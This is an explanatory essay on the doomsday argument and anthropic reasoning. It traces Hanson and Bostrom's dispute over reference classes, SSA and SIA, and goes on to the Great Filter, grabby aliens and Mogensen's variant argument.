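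Hanson showed that this does not follow if there are exactly 100 universes without stones and 900 with them. All these universes make up one possible world, and the only uncertainty is where in it you are. There are 1,000 humans in the universes without stones and 9,000 in the others, so equal weight on slots gives a human a 90% chance of having stones around her. Bostrom apologised for misunderstanding this reply, but then dropped the assumption of exact numbers. He argued that if chance decides how many universes have stones, anyone who finds that she is human must conclude that almost none of them do, which would require her to believe that the coin had landed the same way a thousand times in a row.

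To answer this, Hanson considered two small universes, each with a 10% chance of containing stones. He weighted every slot by the ordinary chance of the whole world it belonged to. For someone who knew she was human, the chance that neither universe had stones was then 81%, as the random process implies. Bostrom replied that the probabilities of slots and worlds are not independent. If a fair coin decides whether each universe has stones, and all slots are equally likely, then before you know that you are human, the coin almost certainly produced stones every time.

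Hanson accepted this and answered that the coins "can't be 'fair' from both perspectives at once". He had chosen to make them fair for someone who already knew she was human, and asked what was wrong with that.

This fits awkwardly with his main argument, in which ordinary probabilities suit someone who doesn't yet know whether she will exist. A single rule can cover both cases if we give each slot the ordinary probability of its world, as Hanson did with the two small universes. Stones then make no difference to someone who knows she is human, and the standard probability of doom is right for someone who also knows the date. But this rule is SIA with stones included, and the stones always cancel out.

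Bostrom had suggested that Hanson could keep SIA and allow only observers into the class. Hanson was not sure that SIA could handle every case of interest, but when Bostrom asked for one it could not handle, he did not give one. Bostrom seems to have been right that the class did not need to include rocks, although excluding them would not have restored the doomsday argument.

### What does "I could have been someone else" mean?

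Bostrom also doubted that the rock hypothesis made sense, because a rock is not a person and so, he thought, "I" could not refer to one. Hanson compared the idea to dying young. Suppose he lives for a hundred years in one universe, but a lava flow kills him at 50 in another. The charred material in the lava is what would have been him if he had lived. Bostrom replied that Hanson's body would have replaced those atoms anyway, and that if they had entered the food chain and become part of somebody else, Hanson would presumably not have been that person.

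Bostrom then imagined a world containing only an apple and a pear. He could see no difference between Hanson being the apple and Bostrom the pear, and the other way round, unless people have souls. Hanson accepted that these were two possibilities, and found them no more metaphysical than the idea that he and Bostrom could have been each other. He had earlier said that he could imagine being female, born in 1400, a chimp or a rock, and that he saw "no boundary beyond which I can't imagine the variation."

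Bostrom answered that talk of being someone else was only shorthand for asking what Hanson should believe if he were still Hanson but had forgotten certain facts about himself. This gives a rough test for the reference class. If you forgot your birthday, you would give a probability of about 1/12 to having been born in March. But if you forgot everything except that you were a material object, you would no longer be a rational being with any probabilities, so rocks fail the test.

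Hanson doubted that anyone could make him forget enough to think he might be "a Martian living on Hermes in 2200". Even if someone could, he did not see why the beliefs of "that poor hypothetical creature" should matter to him. Bostrom conceded that the test gradually breaks down in such cases and said it sets only a lower bound on the class. The concession matters because, if humanity lasts, most of its members may live in a distant future and be as unlike us as Hanson's Martian, and a lower bound doesn't settle whether to count them.

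In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom gives a simpler reply to the worry about identity. SSA only specifies how probable you should consider your own position, given a hypothesis about how many people there are. It doesn't imply that you could have been a 16th-century human, or even that such a statement has any meaning. This answers Hanson's complaint about souls, but it leaves open the choice of reference class, which determines those probabilities.

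Another chapter of the book, *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, gives a further reason to exclude rocks. In one example, a man will be in Room 1 however a coin lands, and a rock will be in Room 2 if the coin lands heads. If you are the man, the chance of heads is clearly 1/2. Bostrom's argument that people who follow SSA win more bets doesn't support counting rocks either, because they can't bet. He leaves open whether to count chimpanzees, Neanderthals, people who have never thought about SSA, superintelligent computers and posthumans, which are the cases that matter for the doomsday argument.

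### Letting the question decide

Leslie thought the choice of reference class might not matter much. *The Doomsday Argument* explains his position with an urn of coloured balls. "Red" is vague, but you can estimate how many red balls the urn holds once you decide which shades to count. If you count different shades, you are asking a different question. Leslie would likewise let us count descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence if we want to know how many of them there will be, and leave them out if we don't.

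This seems to allow absurd classes, such as everyone born in the same week as you or later. You would be very early in that class unless humanity ended soon after your birth. Leslie answers that the prior probability of humanity ending in the week of your birth is so tiny that it stays small even if the doomsday argument greatly increases it.

Bostrom replies that no prior can make different reference classes give the same result. He imagines someone who gives humanity a 25% chance of ending before 2100 and is sure that people who know about the discovery of the structure of DNA will last exactly as long as humanity does. Suppose that an early end means 100 billion humans, five billion of whom know about DNA, while a later end means a trillion humans, 500 billion of whom know. (The population figures are not Bostrom's.) If the class is all humans, the later total is ten times as large, and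 the chance of an early end rises to 77%. If the class is people who know about DNA, the later total is a hundred times as large, and the chance rises to 97%. Both figures are probabilities of the same event, so Leslie can't say that the questions differ.

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, also denies that having several classes is a problem. He was born at about 56° north and imagines knowing nothing about the world beyond that latitude. He can use the number of people born further south in the world, Europe, Britain or Scotland as a rough estimate of the number born further north in the same region. But he can't deliberately choose a nearby landmark. Few people live between him and the edge of the next town, and that isn't evidence of how many live beyond him. Similarly, the small number of people born since the invention of nuclear weapons is no reason to expect an imminent apocalypse.

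Simpson's warning about nearby landmarks is sound, and it supports Hanson's complaint about using the last big change in intelligence as a boundary. But the latitude example leaves out the main difficulty, because estimates for Scotland and for Europe can differ without contradicting each other. Extinction ends every human group at once, so estimates based on different groups can give conflicting probabilities for the same event.

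### Varying the class, or doing without one

Bostrom gives his own solution in *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of *Anthropic Bias*. He reasons about observer-moments, which are brief stretches of an observer's existence, instead of whole observers, and he allows different moments to have different reference classes. In his example, a man with a black beard is created however a coin lands, and a man with a white beard is also created if it lands heads. Each man created spends an hour in the dark and then an hour in the light, when he can see his own beard.

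If all the observer-moments belong to one class, a man who sees that his beard is black should lower the chance of heads from 1/2 to 1/3, because his moment is one of two if the coin landed tails but one of four if it landed heads. The doomsday argument relies on the same kind of shift. But Bostrom says that a man who has seen his beard may use a class that contains only moments like his own, since his position differs from that of someone who hasn't yet seen his. The chance of heads then stays at 1/2. Because this narrower class is allowed but not required, Bostrom considers the doomsday argument inconclusive.

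The same approach works in Hanson's model. A human who knows that it is time 3 could include only humans at time 3 in the reference class. There is one such human in each of the three remaining universes, so the chance of doom soon is 1/3. Hanson's very wide class, which includes every rock, gives the same answer when the universes are the same size. Only certain classes between these extremes raise the probability of doom soon above 1/3.

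Bostrom rejects a reference class that contains only moments that feel exactly like one's own. In a large enough universe, some deluded observer will make almost any observation. If we counted only observers who see exactly what we see, our evidence could never favour a theory on which most observers see it over one on which only a deluded few do. He gives the example of two equally likely theories about three men. On the first, two have black beards and one has a white beard; on the second, one has a black beard and two have white beards. If you are one of the men and your beard is black, the first theory should have a probability of 2/3, but the narrowest class leaves it at 1/2.

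Within these limits, Bostrom suspects that the choice will always be partly subjective, like the choice of a prior. Neal rejects this comparison because a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement, which should not affect what we believe about the facts. He considers the doomsday argument absurd mainly because its answer depends on this arbitrary choice. His objection is convincing when people disagree about whether to count monkeys or posthumans, since they can agree on everything that exists in each possible universe and still get different chances of doom.

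Neal also proves that the choice stops mattering if we accept both SSA and SIA, provided the class includes everyone who could have observed what we observe. In Hanson's model, with humans and posthumans as the class, SIA multiplies the probabilities of doom soon, doom later and the posthuman universe by 1, 3 and 7, and SSA then divides them by the same numbers. Adding monkeys changes the numbers but not the result, which is always 1/3. Neal's own method uses neither assumption and needs no reference class. Someone who accepts SSA but rejects SIA can't use either approach, so they still have to answer Hanson with a principle for choosing the class.

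## What does the dispute mean for estimates of extinction risk?

If Hanson is right, the doomsday argument shouldn't change anyone's estimate of extinction risk, which should be based on possible causes such as wars, plagues and asteroids. That estimate may still be alarming. Hanson ends the essay by granting that humanity may face doom soon and that "we have many reasons to be concerned about this", though he doesn't count the doomsday argument among them.

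Leslie, who accepts the shift toward early doom, treats it as a call for greater caution. *The Doomsday Argument* mentions nuclear disarmament, an early-warning system for meteors, care with high-energy physics experiments and plans for dealing with weapons based on nanotechnology. But the shift strengthens the case for such measures mainly for people who thought the danger was small. In Leslie's calculation, a 5% danger from known hazards becomes 98%. Halving the hazards lowers the starting figure to 2.5%, but the final figure only falls to 96%. For someone whose estimate rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, halving the hazards removes a thousand times as much risk as it would without the shift. (The figures for halving are not Leslie's.)

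Gott went further and put the chance that we will colonize the galaxy at about one in a billion. His rule gives this figure because colonization would mean at least a billion times as many future humans as there have been so far. Like his other forecasts for humanity, it leaves out what else we know about our prospects.

If the population levels off at 12 billion and people live for 80 years, his rule gives a 75% chance that humanity will end within 1,200 years. If the population falls sharply or people live much longer, the same number of births could be spread over millions of years.

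### How large is the shift?

In the essay, Hanson says that the doomsday argument increases the chance of doom soon, but "not by a lot in many cases". One of his sources is a calculation by Korb and Oliver, who suppose that the total number of humans is equally likely to be any whole number of billions up to 2,048 billion, and that you are the 60 billionth. Bostrom reports that taking your birth rank into account lowers the expected total from 994 billion to 562 billion, or by 43%. The 994 seems to be a slip, because it leaves out the 60 billion people already born. The average of the totals still possible is 1,054 billion, so the expected total falls by 47%.

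The risk of an early end changes more than the average does. Under the same assumptions, the chance that no more than 200 billion people will ever live rises from 7% to 34% (these percentages are not Korb and Oliver's).

As Bostrom told Hanson, the effect grows with the logarithm of the largest total allowed. If U is that largest total and r is your birth rank, the expected total falls from about U/2 to about U/ln(U/r), a reduction by a factor of about ln(U/r)/2. A tenfold reduction would require U to be about 30 billion billion people (a figure that is not Bostrom's).

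Korb and Oliver thought this dependence on U was a weakness of the doomsday argument, since we could postpone our expected extinction just by considering larger totals. Bostrom replies that if this worked, nobody would have needed to worry during the Cuban missile crisis. The prior has to come from what we know about the dangers, and he finds a uniform prior implausible, since a total between 100 and 500 billion is surely much more likely than one in a similarly narrow range above 10^20.

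Hanson also cited Kopf and colleagues, who found that the expected total changes little when the prior falls off as a power of the total, unless that power is close to minus two. With a power of minus three, the expected total falls only from 120 billion to 90 billion (again, not their figures). Someone with that prior already expects humanity to end fairly soon, so the argument has less effect on their estimate. Hanson's "many cases" are real, but they don't include the view that the argument affects most, which is that we will either die out soon or spread through the galaxy and become almost impossible to destroy.

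### Does a short human history mean extinction?

Hanson's first objection in August 1998 was that even a valid doomsday argument suggests "change" rather than "doom". A history in which humans turn into posthumans next century contains as few humans as one in which they die out next century. If the reference class includes only humans, the argument raises the odds of both histories by the same factor.

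Proponents can answer this objection by including all intelligent creatures in the reference class. The argument then implies that any descendants we have probably won't be intelligent. Bostrom accepted transformation as a viable alternative to extinction, but thought it "by no means obvious", because it depends on the right choice of reference class. Until someone settles that choice, we can't simply add the doomsday shift to an estimate of extinction risk.

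Aliens could remove the shift altogether. In Bostrom's example, you know that there are a million small civilizations, with 200 billion people each over their whole history, and a million large ones, with 200 trillion each. Humanity is one of these, but you don't know which kind. With Leslie's 5% as the starting point, Bostrom's three steps are:

1. Estimate the danger from its causes. The odds are 19 to 1 that humanity is large.
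2. Take into account that you are human. A random person from all these civilizations is a thousand times as likely to be human if humanity is large, so the odds rise to 19,000 to 1.
3. Take into account that you are among the first 200 billion humans. Everyone in a small civilization is that early, but only one person in a thousand in a large one, so the odds return to 19 to 1.

The arithmetic is the same as in the cancellation by SIA, but here SSA is enough, because all the civilizations actually exist. The same reasoning answers another of Korb and Oliver's objections, that the doomsday argument implies someone who has just heard of it should expect to die before they finish reading Korb and Oliver's article. We know roughly how long other people live, so being early in our experience of the argument is no reason to expect a sudden death.

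We don't know what fraction of alien civilizations are small. Bostrom notes that merely suspecting aliens exist doesn't weaken the argument if we have no idea of that fraction. Suppose we think it equally likely that nine in ten civilizations are large or that only one in ten is. In the first case, about one person in 900 is among the first 200 billion of her species, and in the second, about one in 100. Our being early therefore favours the second case by about nine to one, and our own chance of a long future falls from 50% to 18% (these figures are not Bostrom's).

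He had already made a similar point to Hanson in 1998. The fact that we are not posthumans suggests that there aren't many alien posthumans. Either there are few alien species, which hardly weaken the doomsday argument, or there are many and nearly all die out before becoming posthuman, so we have no reason to expect to do better. Hanson was right that aliens could cancel the shift, but we would have to know far more about them to conclude that they do.

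### The Great Filter

SIA lets Hanson avoid the doomsday argument's conclusion, but it also supports a different argument for pessimism, which starts from another of his 1998 ideas, the Great Filter. The Great Filter is the whole set of obstacles between dead matter and a civilization that lasts and spreads. Space near us looks dead, so only a tiny fraction of planets can ever have produced such a civilization. We have already passed the worst obstacle if it was the origin of life or of intelligence, but we will probably fail if it comes between our stage and the colonization of space.

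In *SIA doomsday*, Grace (2010) argues that SIA makes the second possibility much more likely. Hanson explains why in *Very Bad News* with three possible worlds of three planets each. The filter comes before life in the first world, between life and intelligence in the second, and between intelligence and space colonization in the third. One planet reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, but all three do in the third. If the worlds are equally likely to begin with, SIA raises the probability of the third from 1/3 to 3/5, because it contains three of the five planets where we might be.

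The effect is far larger with a stronger filter. Suppose one star in ten billion produces a spreading civilization. This could be because only one star in ten billion reaches our stage and all of those go on to spread, or because one in 100,000 reaches our stage and one in 100,000 of those goes on to spread. The second hypothesis implies 100,000 times as many civilizations like ours, so under SIA, someone who gave it a probability of one in a thousand should raise that to 99% (these figures are not Grace's).

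Our birth rank doesn't cancel this shift. In Leslie's calculation, each possible history contains exactly one 60 billionth human, however long it lasts. When the filter is late, many more planets have a 60 billionth inhabitant, and knowing our rank doesn't tell us which planet is ours.

Although Hanson had criticized the doomsday argument, he accepted this one at once, writing, "I now drastically increase my estimate of our existential risk", and became much keener on building better refuges. His reason did not involve any particular hazard. Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), applies three rival principles to the filter. Two of them, including SIA, always imply that we have underestimated the risk of extinction, while SSA does so only under some assumptions.

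Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, which draws on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, objects that Grace's argument leaves out simulated people. A civilization that spread across galaxies could use a small part of its resources to simulate people who seem to be in our position. If it simulated a trillion times as many of them per galaxy as there would be real people at our stage if civilizations were common but always failed, SIA would favour successful civilizations by a trillion to one. We would then almost certainly be in a simulation, and we could learn little from SIA about how often civilizations outside simulations fail.

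Xu doesn't endorse SIA, and the conclusion isn't very reassuring, since a simulation might be short. But the objection is strong, because anyone who uses SIA to override ordinary estimates of the risk has no obvious reason to stop using it when it favours simulations.

Stuart Armstrong, who at first accepted Grace's model, raises a different problem in *SIA won't doom you*. We know roughly how old the galaxy and the universe are, and any argument about the filter depends on time. Seeing no other civilizations is weaker evidence of danger ahead if civilizations like ours have only recently begun to appear.

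### Did Hanson later use a reference class himself?

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) examine when advanced life appears. They assume that it requires several very unlikely "hard steps". The chance of completing n of these steps within a time T is proportional to T^n, so advanced life is much more likely to arise on planets that stay habitable much longer than Earth. More than 99% of advanced life should therefore appear after today, unless there are few hard steps and no planet stays habitable for very long.

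The paper explains our apparent earliness with a deadline set by "grabby" civilizations, which expand quickly and will soon fill the universe. After that, no new civilization can arise in empty space as ours did. We are not especially early relative to this deadline. To estimate the timing, the paper assumes that humanity's rank among the starting dates of grabby civilizations is equally likely to fall anywhere from first to last.

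This looks very much like the reasoning Hanson had criticized, but the paper counts the origins of civilizations instead of people. A civilization that fills a million galaxies counts only once, so its population doesn't make our position less likely. The authors say they have no good reason to think that our place and time are unusual among such origins. Hanson had accepted that kind of reasoning in 1998, provided that all else is equal.

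Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, argues that the grabby aliens paper needs a conveniently chosen reference class. The class has to include beings who might evolve around long-lived red dwarf stars, since otherwise we wouldn't seem early, but exclude the inhabitants of grabby civilizations, who would vastly outnumber everyone else and make us seem early again. Lorec, in *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens*, asks a similar question: "if later cosmological history is populous, why am I early?" Counting origins explains why our civilization isn't unusual, but not why any of us belongs to it rather than to a later, larger one.

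Someone who accepts SIA doesn't have to answer Lorec, because under SIA a large later population is no evidence against a hypothesis. But neither is a large number of later civilizations, so our earliness no longer gives us a reason to believe in a deadline. SIA might still support a universe full of grabby civilizations, because it favours hypotheses in which many civilizations reach our stage. That would be a different argument from the one in the paper, which mentions SIA only briefly.

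Tristan Cook, who built his own version of the model, said the paper makes "implicit use of" SSA, and failed to reproduce its conclusion that there are grabby civilizations in our future. Hanson quotes this in *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument* but replies only to the part about timing. He argues that without a deadline we must assume either few hard steps or short-lived planets, and that Cook's priors favoured both from the start. This is a reasonable defence of the deadline, but it doesn't explain why we should compare ourselves with other civilizations' origins.

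The argument from earliness needs a reference class, so Hanson's demand for a principle to choose one applies to it too. But the paper and the essay don't flatly contradict each other, since the essay never rejected all reasoning that assumes our position is typical.

Hanson and colleagues also estimate that quiet civilizations would have to outnumber grabby ones by at least roughly 10,000 to one for there to be at least an even chance that another civilization has existed in our galaxy. A civilization at our stage would then have at most about a one-in-10,000 chance of spreading. This is not an estimate of extinction risk, because a civilization could also fail to spread by becoming permanently limited or choosing to stay at home. Still, anyone who is optimistic about our future in space should expect the galaxy to contain no other civilizations. Hanson and colleagues add that SIA favours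 larger ratios, and hence a smaller chance that we will spread, as Grace had argued.

### Are we too important to have a long future?

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen bases a doomsday argument on our importance instead of our birth rank. Many people concerned about extinction believe we live in a "time of perils", when humanity can destroy itself but hasn't yet spread to other planets. If we survive it, the danger will fall and a vast future may follow. People alive now would then have more influence over that future than almost anyone born later.

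*Doomsday rings twice* measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference that any of her possible actions could make to the value of human history. Suppose ten billion people live during the time of perils and are exceptionally important by this measure. They are 10% of all humans if 100 billion ever live, but only 0.01% if 100 trillion do. Under SSA, being one of them is a thousand times as likely in the shorter history, so a 5% chance of early extinction again becomes 98%.

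Mogensen argues that SIA cancels the shift from learning my birth rank but not the shift from learning that I am important. SIA favours the larger total, but knowing "I am here now", in a place that only I occupy, favours the smaller one and cancels that effect. Learning my birth rank then adds nothing, because being here already implies that I was born before anyone who would exist only in the longer history. But being here doesn't imply that I am important, so learning this should shift the odds again. Using SIA to cancel this second shift would count SIA twice.

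This step seems mistaken. If "here now" picks out a particular place in our century, the person there is equally important under either total, so learning of her importance changes nothing. If "here now" leaves open when and where I live, it is true of everyone and can't favour the smaller total, so SIA can still cancel the shift from importance. Either way, ten billion people have this importance in both histories, and SIA leaves the chance of early extinction at 5%.

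The argument is stronger for someone who rejects SIA. She could resist it by supposing that the danger never subsides, so that people in later centuries are just as important as we are. But Mogensen calculates that a constant 15% risk per century gives a better than even chance of extinction within 450 years. She could instead doubt that we can do much about the risk, which would make us less important. Mogensen leans toward this option. It lets her keep her original estimate of the danger, but gives her less reason than Leslie has to think that greater caution will help.
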